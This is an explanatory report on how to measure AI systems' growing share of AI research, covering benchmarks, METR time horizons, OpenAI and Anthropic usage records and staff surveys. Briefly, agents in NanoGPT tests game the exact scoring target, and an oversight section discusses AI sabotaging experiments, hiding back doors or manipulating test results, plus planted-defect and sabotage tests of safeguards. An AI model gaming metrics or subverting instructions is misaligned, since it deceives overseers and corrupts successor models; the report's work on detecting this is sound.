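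Comparing results with and without AI gives more objective evidence. Chan and colleagues want researchers to set the same tasks for people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If AI alone does best, companies could probably automate more of the work. If mixed teams do best and people mainly check what AI produces, human oversight is still useful. The result depends on the tasks, because long, vague projects tend to favour mixed teams and well-defined ones tend to favour AI. These trials are also expensive and hard to compare over time because the human participants differ.

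Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial that would measure the benefit of additional capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. If both models double the teams' output compared with working without AI, the uplift is large but the newer model adds nothing to it. The feedback loop depends on this added benefit, which comparing work with and without AI does not measure.

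### Whether people still control the research

The AI Security Institute gives a reason to track AI's share of AI research even if progress does not accelerate. The more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. An AI system's mistakes or sabotage could affect its successor if people do not catch them.

To measure how well oversight works, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly sample AI's work, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how it monitored a training run. For each item, the company would note who reviewed it, how serious any defects were and when someone found them. It would then report the share of defective items at each level of review.

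A fall in this share could mean that AI makes fewer mistakes or that reviewers miss more of them. Chan and colleagues also propose telling an AI system to attempt sabotage in a controlled setting and recording how often the company's safeguards catch it. A company could similarly plant defects in AI's work to measure how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers find defects in 2 per cent of the work but catch only 60 per cent of planted defects, the true rate is probably nearer 3.3 per cent. It could be higher still if real defects are harder to spot than planted ones.

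Companies should keep a separate count of incidents in which AI subverts its instructions, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a back door in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, they would record what happened, how they noticed it, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

The raw number of incidents is hard to interpret because it can rise when monitoring improves, and an AI system that is good at hiding its actions will keep it low. It also grows with the amount of work AI does. If agents do 100 times as many tasks and cause ten times as many incidents, the rate per task has fallen by 90%, although there are more incidents to investigate.

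Companies could also list what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. This list takes little effort to produce but may not match practice, since managers can easily grant exceptions and people can approve requests without reading them. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose surveying AI's role in important decisions, such as which models to train and how to divide compute between teams.

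### What other proposals add

CSET and Anthropic both divide the work into engineering, such as writing and running code, and research, such as deciding what to test. Separate figures for the two would be more useful than one average. The AI Security Institute observes that people still set the priorities, so a high average could come almost entirely from automated engineering.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contains a much finer list, with more than 60 tasks in six categories. It is modelled on O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's closest match to an AI researcher includes vague tasks, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's tasks are more specific, such as watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI lists two parts of a task separately if AI might automate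 them at very different times.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task but a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. Averaging them could also be misleading. An average of 4 across 60 tasks could mean that every task rates 4 and a person still oversees all of them, or that 48 rate 5 and 12 rate 0, so AI needs little or no human involvement on most tasks and cannot help with the rest.

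The list could also go out of date. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write each other memos and could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. The list would still help to show which parts of the job a test covers, and companies could use it to survey staff about each task or to classify their records of AI use.

Cunningham and colleagues focus more on the inputs and results of research than on a list of tasks. They want companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask for total research spending and an index of input prices. Dividing spending by the index gives research effort, so if spending triples while prices fall by a fifth, effort has grown 3.75-fold. Better estimates of the return to research depend on measuring this effort.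 No existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

CSET divides its indicators into general measures of AI capability, tests specific to AI research and signs from inside companies. It doubts that better data would settle the argument about an intelligence explosion, because the two sides make different assumptions about how research works and may interpret the same evidence differently. This is a fair objection to measuring the share of work that AI does, since the result would be consistent with either view. It applies less to trials that vary compute, because the two sides should expect different results from them.

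Nearly all the evidence from inside companies depends on what they choose to release. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation to avoid regulation. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

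### Which indicators would reveal a compute bottleneck

If compute held research back, AI labour would grow much faster than progress, and promising experiments would wait for chips. None of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics directly measures that wait. A company could record how long each experiment waits to start and how many never run. It would also have to judge how promising those experiments are, because AI systems can easily fill a queue with poor ideas.

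| Indicator | Who can measure it | Leads or lags | Would it reveal a compute bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tests | Companies and outsiders | Leads | No |
| Results with and without AI | Companies and outsiders | Leads | Only if the trial also varies compute |
| Staff-rated uplift | Companies | Lags | No |
| Share of code or tasks done by AI | Companies | Lags | No |
| Researchers' time | Companies | Lags | Partly, if it includes time spent waiting for experiments |
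| Capital's share of research spending | Companies | Lags | Partly; it suggests how much compute matters now, but not whether labour could replace it |
| Compute for AI researchers and for experiments | Companies, with outside auditors | Lags | Yes, once AI has stopped taking over new tasks |
| Waiting time for experiments | Companies | Lags slightly | Yes, if the waiting experiments are worth running |
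| Growth in efficiency compared with growth in AI labour | Companies | Lags | Partly, because ideas may also have become harder to find |
| Defects in AI's work | Companies | Lags | No, but it could reveal a shortage of human reviewers |
| Incidents of subversion | Companies | Lags | No |

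## How well do AI systems perform on test research tasks?

On test tasks in AI research, agents now do very well when the goal is clear and scoring is automatic. They do worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or what counts as success.

### Contests with human experts

In a research benchmark, testers give an AI agent a machine-learning problem, such as making a training program run faster without making the resulting model worse. The agent gets a working program, some chips and a limit on time or spending, and a script scores its final version of the program. Human experts attempt the same problem under similar limits so that the agent's score can be compared with theirs.

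METR's RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, has seven problems, on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The experts made some progress in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24 per cent. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

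METR has since included RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks, and the best models now complete most of that set as well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

### From task length to time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR summarises an AI agent's results on many tasks as a single length of time, called its time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the length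 at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 94 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

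The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work alone (METR, 2026). Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The people METR times are new to the code, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

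| Model | Time horizon at 50 per cent success | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that looked much too low.

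### When models pass most of the tasks

The May 2026 estimate for Mythos Preview is imprecise because METR had too few hard tasks. If METR had ten tasks of about eight hours each and k were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about seven of them, and a model with a 55-hour horizon about nine. A difference of two tasks, which could easily come from luck or a faulty task, would therefore change the estimate more than threefold. Shorter tasks would hardly help distinguish the two models, because both would pass nearly all of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

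The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6. This is not very reassuring, because METR calculates these intervals by resampling its existing tasks, which can't show how a model would do on longer tasks.

The results also depend on how they are analysed. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but those of older models by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

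Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Tadepalli estimated the return to capability from growth since 2023, which probably includes some progress through this easier range. That would make the estimate too high.

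*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Timing three human attempts at each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. METR therefore often has to estimate how long a person would need for the longest tasks, which makes the human baseline partly a guess.

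### Up to what budget is AI the better buy?

An agent's score also depends on how much the tester lets it spend. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed accounting for this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1 per cent gain takes very roughly 16 hours of labour, or $2,500.

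METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 at $3,300 and GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent, which is what people typically achieve in one or two contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of these changes, worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's.

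These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1 per cent gain costs people only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A gain of 1.5 per cent is small compared with the 57 per cent by which people have cut the training time since early 2025.

The agents also used far more compute than people did. The two contributors set 25 records between them and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, or roughly $300 per record. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, so an agent could spend $7,000 or more on them to achieve the equivalent of one or two records. METR attributes part of this cost to its own set-up, which kept 32 chips available to each agent throughout. Still, the agents ran many more experiments than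 people had needed, so AI labour did not replace experiments in this test.

METR's data on human contributors are more favourable to an intelligence explosion. As contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1 per cent reduction took about the same amount of labour. In Jones's equation, this puts β close to zero, meaning that ideas hardly got harder to find. If that were true of AI research in general, the return to research would be very high. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of working hours are rough. The speedrun also uses a model with only 124 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

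Newer AI models do better on a related contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 models tried to match the human record without help. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the record, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length, and catching up with a record is easier than setting a new one. An agent may also remember some of the human solutions. METR found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name specific improvements from earlier stages of the speedrun.

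### Low-hanging fruit

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why agents do well at first and then fall behind. It compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple within its reach but cannot get the higher ones, however long it works.

Suppose each 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, while an agent can find only four easy ones, for $500 each. The agent spends $2,000 to achieve what would have cost $10,000 in human labour, so its expenditure horizon is $10,000. A second run adds nothing, because the agent has already found the easy improvements. If the next model can find six improvements, it adds only the two that the first one missed.

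In this model, adding more copies of the same agent or more chips does not help. Each new generation brings a one-off gain, and progress then depends on people until a more capable model arrives. Progress would accelerate on its own only if the agents' discoveries expanded what the next model can do by more each time, or made that model arrive sooner.

The model also implies that agents achieve less on a program that other agents have already worked on. This may partly explain the poor NanoGPT result, because the record METR started from already included some AI-written improvements. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional work before they got stuck, but the $3,300 horizon of Opus 4.8 is equivalent to only 22 hours.

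The limit is less abrupt in practice than in the model. METR found that the newer agents kept making gains as they spent thousands of dollars, although each doubling of spending brought only about the same small gain. Judging by Prime Intellect's scores, Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the gap on its first day and another 41 per cent over the following week or so. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the two curves might never cross, and there would then be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, many definitions would count it as full automation.

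Agents can also help people find harder improvements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which people spent eight hours speeding up a training program with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the trial measures the benefit of a better model, not of having AI at all. It was also only a pilot with a single, automatically scored task.

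### What developers conclude from the tests

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In mid-2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers in AI research and that its abilities were on the expected trend. The company gave much the same assessment of the next model in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.)

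In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its safety policy's threshold for automated research either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), objects to this decision because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. A model can speed up research this much and still be unable to replace researchers, so the disagreement is partly about what the threshold should measure.

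Tests played a fairly small part in these judgements. In April, Anthropic said it thought Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic about Mythos 5.1, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, outside evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them.

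METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this finding mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

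### Choosing ideas and judging results

The most favourable evidence on research judgement comes from Anthropic, which compared the next research steps proposed by Claude with those proposed by its researchers. In April 2026, Claude's proposals won 64 per cent of the comparisons. This is notable because sceptics expect choosing the next step to be one of the tasks that people keep. But choosing the next step in an existing project is a narrower decision than choosing which project to start. Also, nobody knows whether the preferred proposal would have led to a better result unless someone carries out both.

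Agents have done worse when they had to plan a whole piece of work. For one task in METR's November update, AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On an open-ended research task in METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise.

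The NanoGPT runs give more detailed examples of poor judgement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them with slightly different settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some changes exploited the exact target, such as by stopping training at the first check that happened to reach it. The two weakest models mistook random variation between runs for progress. The agents also had some good ideas, and the maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

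Poor judgement also wastes compute. Davidson expects more capable AI researchers to get more from each experiment, but the agents METR tested in July were still far from doing this.

### What the tests leave out

Most research tests have a goal that a script can check, but researchers often have to work out what the goal should be. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas an employee usually works in a large codebase that colleagues keep changing and has to know why they made earlier choices.

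These differences may help explain why AI does less well on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks also differ from METR's.

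Feedback is unusually fast in the tests, too. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of changes in a few days. A researcher working on a leading model may not know whether a change helps until the company has spent millions of dollars on training. METR (2026) also points out that pre-training is only one part of AI research, and that nobody knows how faster progress in pre-training would affect AI research as a whole.

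Agents in a test also don't have to compete for chips. METR's time horizon doesn't fully specify how much compute an agent may use for experiments, and in the NanoGPT runs each agent had 32 H100s to itself. Giving 10,000 agents the same number would take 320,000 chips. In the earlier estimate for OpenAI, a tenfold increase in AI researchers left at most about eight chips for each. An agent that does well with 32 chips could therefore be much less productive in a company that runs as many agents as it can.

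## What do company records and staff surveys show?

AI companies also keep records of what agents do in the companies' own research, where the goals are less clear than in tests and the code keeps changing. Records from OpenAI and Anthropic show that their staff used agents far more in 2026 than in 2025. Most of these records count activity, so it is harder to tell how much more research got done as a result.

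### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail at many of these tasks. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

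Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Token use also grew outside research. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025.

OpenAI published a second report in November. The table compares its figures with those from September. The November figures are as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

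| Agent use in OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time per researcher, in eight-hour working days | 3.1 a day | 5.7 a day |
| Median researcher's use, at public prices | More than $600 a day | $2,400 a day |
| Use at the 90th percentile, at public prices | More than $7,000 a day | $23,000 a day |

The first row measures agents' running time regardless of results, so an agent that works all night on a problem and fails adds as much to the total as one that solves it. A running time of 5.7 working days is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents working around the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the September figure likewise measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects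 as researchers.

The median researcher's spending roughly quadrupled between August and October, while agents ran for less than twice as long. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other an average, but it suggests that an hour of agent work became more expensive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lists more expensive models, changes in how agents behave and more activity as possible reasons for the rise in spending. The spending figures alone would therefore overstate the growth in work.

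OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Posts have declined on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Agents have evidently taken over some work that used to interrupt other people, which a count of tokens could not show.

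The November report also estimates how much effort researchers put into each area. Between January and September, work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent, and its absolute increase was the largest of any research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so the increase is weak evidence about automation.

### How often agents succeed

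OpenAI's most informative figures are for tasks that agents complete without human intervention. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, and from August to mid-October it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

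An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded, and the length of each task is also an estimate. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were unclear, this method would give a success rate of 57 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so they are not comparable with those from September. The September report also counted some successes that needed human help. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

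The overall success rate can also change when researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. Suppose they delegate only monitoring tasks, of which agents complete 79 per cent successfully, and serving tasks, of which agents complete 25 per cent. If monitoring grows from 10 to 39 per cent of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 46 per cent, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

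Monitoring grew in 2026, which could account for some of the improvement. But OpenAI also observed researchers delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the rate. The company warns that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. Still, at least part of the increase is probably real, since newer models also did much better on fixed tests over the same period.

Even an accurate success rate does not directly measure time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it to an agent takes half an hour of writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, a saving of 6 per cent. At 46 per cent, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 per cent. Doubling the success rate increases the saving almost fivefold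 in this example because delegating takes half an hour at either rate.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted as successes only those in which the user did not have to correct the agent. This judge could miss the same mistakes as the agent, and users may leave errors uncorrected because they do not notice them.

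The company's estimate that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development also relies partly on Claude's ratings. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by the time people would need to do them. The share was below 1 per cent in February. The rise over six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but some of it could come from tasks where a fairly small improvement moved AI from "helping" to "leading".

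### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute.

If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff does as well as the full team without them, each remaining person does the work of 1.67 people. The two answers together also give a rough idea of how much compute matters. Suppose the pace of research is compute^α × labour^(1−α), which is the case where σ is 1. If losing 30 per cent of the compute is as bad as losing 40 per cent of the staff, then

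0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α)

This gives an α of about 0.59. Both sides then equal 0.81, so the agents make the team about 1.23 times as fast. An α of 0.59 is at the bottom of the range that Ho and Whitfill guessed from companies' spending.

The calculation depends on assuming that σ is 1, which is one of the main points in dispute. It also treats the two median answers as if they came from the same person. People may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, and some may have imagined going back to older agents instead of having none. Still, the answers suggest a gain far smaller than the growth in agent use, and people who work with the agents every day treat compute as harder to give up than staff.

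### Eight times as much code

Before Anthropic released its Claude Code agent in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80 per cent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given about the same figure for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

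Anthropic found that the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the increase might imply for researchers' total output. Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half of researchers' time before AI. In the simplest version, AI speeds up only the coding, and

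uplift = (increase in code)^a

where a is the share of time that used to go on coding. With eight times as much code and an a of 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.8.

Researchers may also change how they divide their time. Whether they spend more or less of it on coding depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which is an elasticity of substitution between two kinds of labour. (It is a different σ from the one for labour and compute.) If AI makes coding s times as fast and researchers divide their time as well as possible,

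uplift = [a × s^(σ−1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(σ−1))

For each value of σ, only one value of s produces exactly eight times as much code.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5 per cent | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.9 times |

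The uplift hardly changes. If extra code is of little use without other work (low σ), researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce this much code. That frees nearly half their time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute for other work (high σ), they code for most of the day, and a smaller speed-up explains the increase. Kwa considers values of σ below about 0.5 implausible, because researchers would then have to spend less than 17 per cent of their time coding. If σ were zero, no speed-up in coding could more than double the amount of code.

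The estimate is much more sensitive to a. With σ at 1, the uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70 per cent. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues and acquaintances found reasonable, but is quite unsure of it.

A more basic objection is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code and an uplift of 2.1. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so more verbose code probably accounts for little of the later rise.

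AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but the company had never thought them worth that much of an engineer's time. Some of the extra code may also have gone into products instead of research.

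Kwa's formula allows for extra code being less valuable, but only if researchers divide their time to get the most research done. They may instead write more code because it has become more fun, or because colleagues can easily see it. One of Kwa's colleagues suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the remaining code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

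The argument is fairly strong evidence that coding agents have noticeably raised researchers' output, but it doesn't establish whether the factor is 1.6 or 2.8. If compute stays fixed, the pace of research also rises by less than researchers' output. With a weight of 0.45 for compute, an estimate that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold increase in output would make research 1.8 times as fast. With the weight of 0.59 implied by OpenAI's survey, research would be 1.5 times as fast.

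Epoch AI tried to measure AI's effect on engineers from outside the company, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex. AI judges estimated how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI regards these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. A change merged on one day may also have taken several days' work.

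### Staff estimates and experiments

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust staff estimates. METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each of their tasks. With AI, the developers took about 20 per cent longer on average, yet they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They were working on code they knew very well, with models that are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant to how far staff estimates can be trusted.

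METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from the second half of 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks that would have shown the largest gains were the most likely to be missing. Trials that require people to work without AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

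Self-reports have moved much further than the experiments.

| Source of the estimate | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| 16 Anthropic staff, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Median of 2 times |
| 130 Anthropic research staff, on Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | Median of 4 times |
| METR's survey (May 2026) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Highest figure reported from Anthropic | Roughly 12 times |

Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower than fourfold, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times as fast as they could without AI. A writer for Redwood Research who had talked to Anthropic employees guessed that Mythos Preview was only as useful as making everyone work about 1.55 times as fast.

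Overconfidence of the kind METR found could explain part of this difference. The developers in the 2025 trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.83 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4 would mean an actual uplift of about 2.7. But nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as AI gets better. People at Anthropic have much more practice with these tools than the developers in the trial, and more reason to believe in them.

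The wording of a survey question can affect the measured uplift more than any bias in the answers. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. Doing the same work as before would now take 22 hours instead of 40, which is an uplift of 1.8. But if the engineer still codes for 20 hours a week, the work now done in a week would have taken 220 hours without AI, which is an uplift of 5.5. Both figures are accurate, but the second counts all the extra code as if it were worth writing by hand. Anthropic tried to avoid this in March by asking about projects that people would have worked on even without AI.

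These questions don't cover the whole company's progress. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models had produced a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. The 16 staff surveyed about Opus 4.6, released that month, reported a median doubling of their own productivity. The two estimates could both be right if other work, or a shortage of compute, kept most of the individual gains from speeding up the company as a whole.

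METR's pilot trial with Fable 5 did not require anyone to work without AI. It measured a 1.8-fold gain over an older model, but on a single optimisation task. No randomised trial has yet tested current models on the ordinary work of a leading AI company, so the larger claims of uplift rest mostly on what staff believe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

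METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results.

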